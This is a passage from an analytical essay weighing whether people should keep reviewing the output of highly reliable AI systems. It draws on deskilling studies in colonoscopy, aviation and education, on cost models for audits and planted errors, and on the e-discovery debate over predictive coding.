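3. Reviewing the system's output uses the skill.

They conclude that people should keep reviewing even when the checks find nothing. Research on deskilling mostly concerns the second premise. Much less of it concerns the third, and some of it is evidence against the third.

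### The operators Bainbridge described

People who make this argument usually cite *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who automate a plant leave the operator two jobs, watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Watching gives no practice in taking over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual.

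Knowledge fades as well, because people recall quickly only what they use often. Bainbridge added that this kind of knowledge develops only when people act on it and see the result, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never have those skills. The most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore require the most spending on training.

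But Bainbridge's operators were already a kind of reviewer, and she did not think watching would keep them competent. Managers often made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

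Full review is more demanding than watching dials, so her paper doesn't settle whether full review preserves skill. More recent studies have looked at people who examine the work closely with a machine's help.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. Because of a trial at the centres, it was on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months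 before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the centres introduced AI | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its original level. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

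Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

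Some of the fall may also be a statistical effect. The rate among the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Groups that start unusually high tend to fall back towards the average, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened at the centres with the highest initial rates.

The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt that the Polish doctors lost only their unaided skill. Across 20 randomised trials, software of this kind raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points, so doctors who had lost nothing else should have done better with AI than they had before it arrived. The Polish doctors did slightly worse, though that difference may be due to chance. Heavier workloads, different patients, or less careful examination even with the software on would have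 lowered both of the later rates.

Whatever caused the decline, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced as before, so the growths they stopped finding were apparently the less dangerous ones.

Two later studies did not find a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was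 about the same as their first.

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the Norwegian result is imprecise enough that, for the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

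*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese hospital over three years, during which half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that developers of the software were on the research team, but it wrongly says that the decline in Poland was largest among less experienced doctors. Critics noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura's team, attributes the gap mainly to differences between the patients that the matching missed, and accepts that the studies of deskilling differ too much to support definite conclusions.

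There is therefore little evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. It seems more plausible that doctors become dependent in the short term, so that those who are used to the AI's marks search less well on days without them.

If the deskilling effect in Poland is real, it would be awkward for defenders of review, because close review of the software's output was not enough to preserve the doctors' unaided skill. The doctors still inspected every bowel themselves, with the software's marks on the screen, which is about as close as review gets.

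### Pilots who supervise the autopilot

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. They switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots managed without them.

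The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and working the controls, were mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the system that tells pilots how to steer switched off. Their cognitive skills were worse, and many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, or noticing that an instrument had failed. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons early in their training, but none still practised it. When they had to navigate this way in the simulator, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet.

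The result fits an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971, which trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but forgot many procedures. Reviewers of AI output, like pilots recalling procedures, depend mostly on cognitive skills.

The airline pilots' standard procedures already required them to review the computer's work as it flew the plane. When it calculated a new point at which to begin descending, the pilots were supposed to make a rough calculation of their own, and when it changed course, they were supposed to consult a chart. Their ability to do these tasks unaided had still declined.

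Casner and colleagues' explanation gives defenders of review some support. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the automation did everything, and 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Those whose minds wandered more under automation did worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they remain "actively engaged in supervising the automation".

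This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, but it is a correlation among 16 pilots. More capable or more interested pilots might concentrate better and also remember more. If concentration does explain why they remember more, review preserves skill only when the reviewer is thinking about the work, and attention tends to fade when a system is nearly always right.

Hand-eye skills may be less secure than Casner's results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand without the usual guidance. Recent practice predicted precise flying better than total experience did. Pilots may also not notice their skills declining. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed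 they had kept a high degree of skill, but they flew every manoeuvre below the standard required for an American airline licence. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers could take over should therefore test them rather than rely on their confidence.

### Learners with an AI assistant

Research on students and programmers concerns people who are still learning a skill. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey, some of whom used GPT-4 to practise mathematics. Compared with pupils who never had it, those with an ordinary chat version got 48% better marks in practice but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

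In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for programmers. They had 52 people, most of them junior engineers, complete two tasks with a Python library new to them and then take a quiz. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing code. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

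Both experiments measured learning over a short time, so they can't show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Mitchell and colleagues cite research which found that experienced developers over-relied on coding agents in languages new to them and became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. This weak reviewing may have come from lost skill, lost attention or both.

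### Checking compared with doing

If producing an answer exercises different abilities from reading one, a person who reviews all day can still lose the ability to do the work. For example, a lawyer who checks citations practises looking up cases but not finding an argument that nobody has suggested to her.

Experiments on memory support the same conclusion. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. A week later, those who had written down what they remembered recalled 56% of the passage, and those who had reread it recalled 42%. However, a reviewer who traces each figure to its source is doing something more active than rereading.

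In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina came closer to the question by testing what people learned from making nutrition decisions with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. People who saw a recommendation and its explanation made better decisions but learned nothing measurable. The same was true of people who made their own choice before seeing both. People did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to work out the decision themselves. The experiments tested how beginners gain knowledge, which may differ from how experts keep it.

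Reading finished answers can still teach beginners a lot. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students learned algebra faster by studying solved problems than by solving the same problems themselves. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues later showed that this advantage reverses as learners gain experience. Review might therefore be a reasonable way to start training people but a poor way to maintain experts' skills. However, the solved problems in those experiments were correct and showed every step, whereas a reviewer often sees only a final answer that might be wrong.

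Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers suggests that how people review matters. Those who left the coding to the AI scored below 40% on the quiz on average. Two participants let it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored well above average. Their approach resembles full review, while leaving the coding to the AI resembles sign-off, but two people who chose their own method are very weak evidence.

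Review is also closer to doing the work in some jobs than in others. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before seeing the software's result does what she would do without software, but an engineer who reviews 500 lines of code does not design them. The third premise is therefore most plausible for diagnosis and inspection, and least plausible for writing, programming and planning.

### Other ways to stay in practice

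Bainbridge's preferred remedy, regular work without the machine, now has many supporters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off and separately recording how doctors perform with and without it. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar suggestion from Prasanna Tambe, the group's co-director. Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommends practice in flight or on simulators, and that some airlines encourage pilots to turn the automation off occasionally.

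Such practice can be much cheaper than full review. Suppose a firm with 100,000 outputs a year pays its ten reviewers $80 an hour, so the $4 check in the worked example takes three minutes. Full review then takes 5,000 hours a year and costs $400,000. If each reviewer instead spends two hours a week for 46 weeks doing the job without AI, that takes 920 hours and costs about $74,000, and the firm can use the work they produce. There is no good evidence that either two hours a week of this practice or 500 hours a year of checking is enough to keep a reviewer competent.

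Working without AI leaves some of the people who receive the result worse off. If the 8.1-point gain in adenoma detection in the randomised trials holds in ordinary practice, about one colonoscopy patient in twelve has an adenoma that the doctor would find with AI but miss without it. The loss may be smaller with experienced doctors, since those in the Norwegian study found no more polyps with the software than without it. When scans can wait, a hospital can avoid most of the loss by having a radiologist read a sample unaided and then running the software on the same scans. The radiologist gets the practice, and the software can still catch what she missed.

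Simulators carry no such risk to patients or passengers, and trainers can use them to rehearse failures too dangerous to practise on real equipment. Bainbridge pointed out that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for diagnosis more than set responses. Simulators may also be a weak substitute for real work. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists over-reliance on simulator training among the causes of eroding flying skills, along with restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. An office that asks people to work without AI but still judges them on speed would discourage practice in the same way.

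Reviewers could also commit to their own answer before they see the system's. This makes review real practice, but it saves no time, so most firms could do it only for a sample of cases. Gajos and Mamykina's second group, who did this, also learned no more than people who saw the recommendation from the start. Their participants were not told which decisions had been right. Reviewers who also learn the true outcome, as radiologists can when a biopsy result comes back, might benefit more.

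Unlike these alternatives, full review also catches errors, but the formula for V already includes that benefit. The only further benefit to count here is any skill that full review preserves beyond what the alternatives would, and for production work there may be none.

### Skills nobody may need again

Critics can also reject the first premise. Few people worry that accountants can no longer add long columns of figures by hand, because nobody expects calculators to disappear. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, distinguishing deskilling from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor might search each frame less intently but take more care to see the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to maintain the abilities people need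 when the software is absent or misleading.

When software fails, whether a person has to take over depends largely on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap, and considered human takeover for cases where it is not, such as an aircraft in flight. If the software that drafts a firm's contracts fails, the firm can usually wait a day or hire a lawyer, but a hospital whose triage software fails on a busy night can do neither. Organisations can also misjudge which skills are obsolete. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have replaced it, and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites.

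Even where nobody will take over from the system, an organisation needs competent people to check a sample of outputs, compare a new model with the old one and decide whether a complaint is justified. A few such people may be enough, so this part of the argument supports keeping a small group in practice rather than having everyone read everything.

Defenders reply that even a small group has to be replaced. Much of the work that taught beginners is what AI takes over first. A KPMG partner writing in Business Today describes credit analysts and claims specialists who built their judgement by doing routine cases and having their mistakes corrected. If careers last 30 years, a profession that stops training beginners loses about a third of its competent people within ten years. The shortage is hard to notice at first because those who remain are the most experienced.

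The Norwegian colonoscopy study is somewhat reassuring, since the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and were no worse after they stopped using it. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All seven had also done at least 100 beforehand, so the study doesn't show how AI affects someone who uses it from the first day.

The KPMG partner would rebuild the apprenticeship with periods of hands-on work, reviews done alongside the AI, and libraries of cases that contain planted errors. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors in an exercise avoid this problem because they give trainees no reason to distrust the real system. Reviewing real output could also be part of this training, especially early on, when studying finished answers seems to help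 most. For this, trainees would need a teacher who knows which outputs are wrong, because a beginner who approves 1,000 outputs containing a single error learns almost nothing about errors.

Employers have a reason to leave this training to others. A firm that pays beginners to do work that software does faster bears the whole cost, and a competitor can hire them once they are good. A profession that licenses its members can impose the cost on everyone. American pilots who go six months without the required practice are not allowed to fly on instruments until they catch up, whichever airline employs them. Most programmers and analysts have no licensing body that could set such a rule.

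## Evidence that would settle the dispute

An organisation could measure most of the quantities the two sides disagree about, but it loses the easiest source of data when it stops reviewing. While people check every output, their corrections provide a running count of errors. After they stop, the belief that the system is reliable rests on increasingly old data.

A reviewer's corrections also don't show what share of the errors she catches. If she rightly corrects six outputs in 10,000, she may be catching 60% of the errors of a system that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, or 10% of the errors of a system that is wrong six times in 1,000. Her log gives only p·d, the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so the organisation has to measure the two rates separately.

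### Random audits

A firm that has dropped full review can still estimate the error rate by having experts examine a random sample. Suppose it produces 500,000 outputs a year and audits 2% of them, or 10,000. If the system errs once in 1,000 outputs, the sample contains about ten errors, and auditors who catch 60% of them find about six. At $4 a check, the audit costs $40,000, compared with $2 million for full review.

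Six errors support only a rough estimate. After allowing for chance and for the 60% catch rate, the true error rate could be between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 460. The firm would also be slow to notice a decline in reliability. If it investigated whenever auditors found 11 or more errors in a year, it would raise a false alarm in about 4% of years and have a 65% chance each year of noticing a doubled error rate.

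The auditors' mistakes can distort the estimate much more. If they wrongly condemn 0.5% of correct outputs, they report about 50 false errors along with the six real ones, and the system's error rate looks more than five times higher than it is. A second expert can re-examine those 56 with little effort and clear most of the false ones, but nobody re-examines the four errors the auditors missed.

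Auditors should judge each case before they see the system's answer, so that they don't simply agree with it. But experts who work blind often disagree. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), researchers had two more assessors per topic repeat the judgements behind a standard test of search engines. The assessors agreed poorly, although the ranking of the search engines stayed the same. When the researchers scored the assessors as if they were search engines, the test could no longer meaningfully distinguish the best performers. An audit of a very accurate system may similarly measure disagreement among the auditors more than the system's errors.

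### Planted errors as a measurement

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by seeding the output with errors, because it knows where they are. For a catch rate d and n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(d(1 − d)/n). Estimating a 60% catch rate to within 10 points takes about 93 seeded errors, and to within 5 points about 369. If 1 in 1,000 outputs contains a real error, the firm would need about 93,000 outputs to collect 93 real errors, and would still have to identify them.

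Planting errors changes the behaviour that the firm is trying to measure. If it hides 93 errors among 10,000 outputs, reviewers meet errors about ten times as often as usual and probably miss a smaller share of them, so the test probably overstates their catch rate in ordinary work. If it spreads the 93 over 500,000 outputs, which already contain 500 natural errors, reviewers meet errors less than a fifth more often than usual, but they have to read all 500,000.

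Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones also inflate the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of altered digits and 20% of missing clauses. If three-quarters of the planted errors are altered digits, the measured catch rate is about 73%. If three-quarters of the real errors are missing clauses, the true rate is about 38%. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing invented errors with real ones from the past to make them harder to recognise. But a collection of past errors includes only those that somebody caught, so it leaves out the kinds that everyone misses.

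The catch rate can also be estimated without planting errors, by having two reviewers check the same outputs independently. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 50, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and about 100 errors in all. Together they found 80, so both missed about 20. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by the same method. The method overstates the catch rate when some errors are obvious to both reviewers and others are invisible to both.

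### Overrides judged afterwards

If a log records the system's answer, the reviewer's change and her reason, an expert can later judge which answer was right. When overrides are rare, the expert could examine every one. The reviewer in the worked example makes about 56 overrides per 10,000 outputs at an error rate of 0.1%. The expert should see both answers without knowing which came from the system.

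Actual outcomes are better evidence than an expert's opinion, but an override often prevents anyone from learning what the system's answer would have led to. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, a firm could let the system's answer stand in a random tenth of the overridden cases and track the results. Where they aren't, it could assign cases to reviewers at random and compare the results, much as the bail researchers used the rotation of judges. Reviewers also have to record every change. If a reviewer edits a paragraph without logging it, the measured wrong-override rate will be too low.

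In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) consider a manager who might receive a recommendation to hire, a recommendation not to hire, or none. Her decision could differ in each case, but a log records only the decision she made. If the system withholds its recommendation at random, the firm can learn how often managers make the right choice unaided and how often the advice changes their minds.

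In an online experiment, each participant made 25 mock hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. How well reviewers override a system might therefore depend on its design, so a firm should measure overrides again after it changes how the system presents its answers.

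### Removing review at random

None of these measurements gives the net effect of review, which combines caught errors, wrong overrides, delay and cost. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and a reviewer with a high catch rate can still fail to do that. The most direct test is to release a random half of the outputs without review and compare the results with those of the reviewed half. The MASAI and AITIC trials were similar, though both also changed what the remaining readers saw.

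The number of outputs needed for a trial depends on what the reviewer does. The numbers in the table are calculated for a system that makes ten errors per 10,000 outputs and a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Reviewer | Errors left per 10,000 after review | Outputs needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 60% of errors and never spoils a correct output | 4 | about 30,000 |
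| Catches 60% and spoils 0.5% of correct outputs | 54 | about 2,600 |
| Catches 30% and spoils 0.04% | 11 | about 1.6 million |

A firm with 500,000 outputs a year could run either of the first two trials within months. It could not run the third but wouldn't need to, because a reviewer who changes the number of errors so little can't be worth $4 a check unless the few errors she catches are unusually costly.

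A trial that compares reviewed and unreviewed output can make review look less useful than it is. If a reviewer spots a repeated fault and an engineer fixes it, the unreviewed output improves too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Assigning whole offices or product lines to each group would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need many of them. A short trial also can't show whether people lose skill after they stop reviewing.

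### Tests without the AI

An organisation can measure skill by giving people cases with known answers to solve without AI every six months or so. Falling scores would show that people are losing skill, but not whether review slows the loss. To learn that, an employer or professional body would have to randomly assign people to full review, regular work without AI, or neither, and test them all a year later.

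Detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) between two of those three groups takes about 63 people in each, or 189 in total. The Polish colonoscopy study followed 19 doctors, and the Norwegian one followed 13. Few firms employ 189 people in the same reviewing job, so several firms would have to take part.

People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the scores show what they can do more than what they usually do. Frequent tests also give staff useful practice, which hides the decline that the tests are supposed to detect. Cases with settled answers are rarely the unusual ones in which a person would most need to take over.

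### One failure in a million

Suppose a firm worries about a failure that occurs once in a million outputs, and a reviewer catches 60% of such failures without spoiling any good outputs. The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so the reviewed and unreviewed groups would each need about 30 million outputs, a thousand times as many as at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A firm with 500,000 outputs a year would take about 122 years to finish. An audit would be no quicker. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million checks with no failures, or 300 years at 10,000 checks a year. A hundred such firms could finish the trial in about 15 months by pooling their outputs, but only if they used the same system and reported their failures honestly.

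The firm can still measure how often the reviewer catches such failures. In the earlier example of a $50 million failure with a one-in-a-million chance per output, review pays if her chance of catching the failure is above 12%. The firm could construct 25 realistic versions of the failure and hide them among the outputs she reviews. If she missed all 25, the rule of three would put her catch rate below 3/25, or 12%, and review would not be worth its cost against that failure. If she caught eight, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 54%, and review would pay.

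Those 25 cases can replace 60 million ordinary outputs only if the planted versions resemble the real failure and the guess of one in a million is about right. If the true chance is one in ten million, even a perfect reviewer saves only $5 per output and costs $6. If it is one in 100,000, she needs to catch only 1.2% of failures to cover her cost. The firm has to base its guess on near misses, tests with unusual inputs and the records of other organisations, and should work out whether a tenfold error would change its decision. It can't plant versions of failures that nobody has imagined, so the best substitute is to limit what any single output can do.

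### How lawyers argued over document searches

Lawyers have already had a dispute much like this one. During discovery in American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Teams of lawyers used to read every document, and many regarded this as the standard for judging any other method. In predictive coding, lawyers label some of the documents, and software learns from the labels and sorts the rest. Two measures of the result are recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant.

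*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared technology-assisted review with human review, using data from TREC, a search-technology contest run by a US government institute. The contest used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and seven invented requests for documents. For five of the requests, the paper compared the results of two teams, from the search firm H5 and the University of Waterloo, with the judgements of law students and professional reviewers who had read a sample of documents for each request. A senior lawyer settled disagreements whenever a team appealed.

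| Subject of the request | Recall: software-assisted | Recall: people reading | Precision: software-assisted | Precision: people reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
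| Football and football gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was highly significant, but the difference in average recall could have been due to chance. People on the software teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the human readers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of these misses to be plain mistakes, such as marking an email about shredding irrelevant to a request about destroying documents, and only 4% to be debatable.

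Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) objected in *Humans Against the Machines* that Grossman and Cormack had picked the two best of 11 teams, and that Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. Across all 24 entries, the software teams' average recall was 41.4%, below the human readers' 59.3%. Many of the readers were student volunteers. The software teams could appeal against judgements they disliked, but the readers took no part in the appeals. The most serious objection to the argument about full review is that people on the software teams had removed many of the software's bad selections. At Waterloo, somebody had read every document the team submitted.

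Grossman and Cormack had anticipated the first objection by adjusting their significance tests for the number of teams, and the results held up. The average of all 24 entries isn't a fair comparison because it includes some deliberately low-effort attempts, one of which found 0.9% of the relevant documents. The last objection does limit the study, which is good evidence that software with selective review can beat full reading but doesn't provide evidence about software without review.

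In February 2012, while the dispute was still unsettled, Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of predictive coding to search about three million emails in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex-discrimination case. In a passage reproduced in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, he cited their study and wrote that a good method should beat the alternatives on both recall and precision, without costing more than the stakes of the lawsuit justify. The defendant wanted its lawyers to stop after the 40,000 top-ranked documents, but Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone had seen the results. The agreed procedure also required lawyers to read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected.

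Sampling the rejected documents is a random audit for errors that nobody would otherwise see, and it has the same limits as any audit. Even if the lawyers had found nothing relevant among the 2,399, a pile of three million could still have contained up to about 3,750 relevant documents, by the rule of three.

Keeling and his co-authors also had lawyers review the software's selections in a real case, with blind experts judging the results. They first claimed that the lawyers had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% with very little loss of recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, showed that the figures were inconsistent. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) then published the full counts in *Humans Against the Machines*, a reply with the same main title as their first paper. Of 1,602 sampled documents that the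 software had selected, 355 were irrelevant, and the lawyers removed 161 of them. They also rejected 57 of the 1,247 relevant ones.

By these counts, the reviewers caught 45% of the software's errors and wrongly overrode 4.6% of its correct selections. Organisations seldom publish both rates for the same reviewers on the same work. Review helped because the software was wrong 22% of the time, and it cut the number of errors in the sample from 355 to 251. If both rates stayed the same, review would stop reducing errors once the software was wrong less than about 9% of the time. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the lawyers would wrongly reject about 460 correct selections in every 10,000 and catch only four or five wrong ones. They would probably reject far fewer documents if nearly all were relevant, so assuming fixed rates probably overstates the harm of review.

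Wrongly including a document may expose the secrets of the side that hands it over, while wrongly rejecting one deprives the other side of evidence. The reply gives more weight to precision, but Grossman and Cormack pointed out that the 2020 article had called recall the more important measure for courts.

In the same case, a sample of documents below the software's cutoff suggested that the lawyers had left behind about 251,551 of 3,448,540 relevant documents, a recall of 92.7%. That sample couldn't include relevant documents that the lawyers had wrongly rejected above the cutoff, of which there would have been about 118,000 at the measured rate. An organisation that audits only its software's decisions will miss the errors its reviewers make afterwards.

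Generative AI has reopened the question of how much of the software's work lawyers should read, because the earlier studies do not show how well a language model does. The older software could not start until lawyers had labelled documents from the case, so they had human judgements to measure it against. A language model can sort documents from a written description of what is relevant, so lawyers have to pay separately for labels used only for measurement.

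Tests of document review also lack a reliable standard for what counts as correct. In an older study that Grossman and Cormack describe, a team of reviewers had a recall of 77% when a senior lawyer settled the disputed cases, but 49% when measured against the documents originally handed over. The official overview of the 2011 contest, as quoted by eDiscovery Daily, concluded that the best software-assisted efforts already had recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured". A better model might therefore show little or no improvement on such a test.

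### Results that would decide each claim

For each claim, the table lists the result that would support or refute it and the closest evidence so far. A fair test has to use a system that is nearly always right.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it | Does such a result exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review is wasteful | In a randomised trial, removing review adds less loss than the review cost | Removing review adds more loss than it saves | Partly. MASAI supports fewer readings in breast screening, but comparable trials for office work or code are lacking |
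| Reviewers miss most rare errors | They catch well under half of realistic errors planted at the natural rate | They catch most of them | Partly. Laboratory and mammography experiments point this way, but few workplaces have published catch rates |
| Wrong overrides make review harmful | Blind judges find that overrides cost more than they save | Overrides save more than they cost | Yes for bail decisions, but with a much less accurate system. In Keeling and colleagues' legal case, overrides reduced errors |
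| Review is liability theatre | Logs show approvals too fast for anyone to have read the output, and reviewers miss nearly all planted errors | Reviewers spend enough time and catch planted errors | For Cigna, according to former employees and internal documents. How common this is remains unknown |
| Review is a worthwhile margin against rare disasters | Reviewers catch enough realistic versions of the disaster to cover the cost, even with cheaper barriers in place | They miss nearly all of them | No. The evidence consists mainly of famous cases |
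| Review keeps people competent | After a year, reviewers do better on unaided tests than people assigned to neither review nor practice, and as well as people who practise at equal cost | Reviewers do no better than people who do neither | No. The colonoscopy studies disagree, and none compared review with practice |
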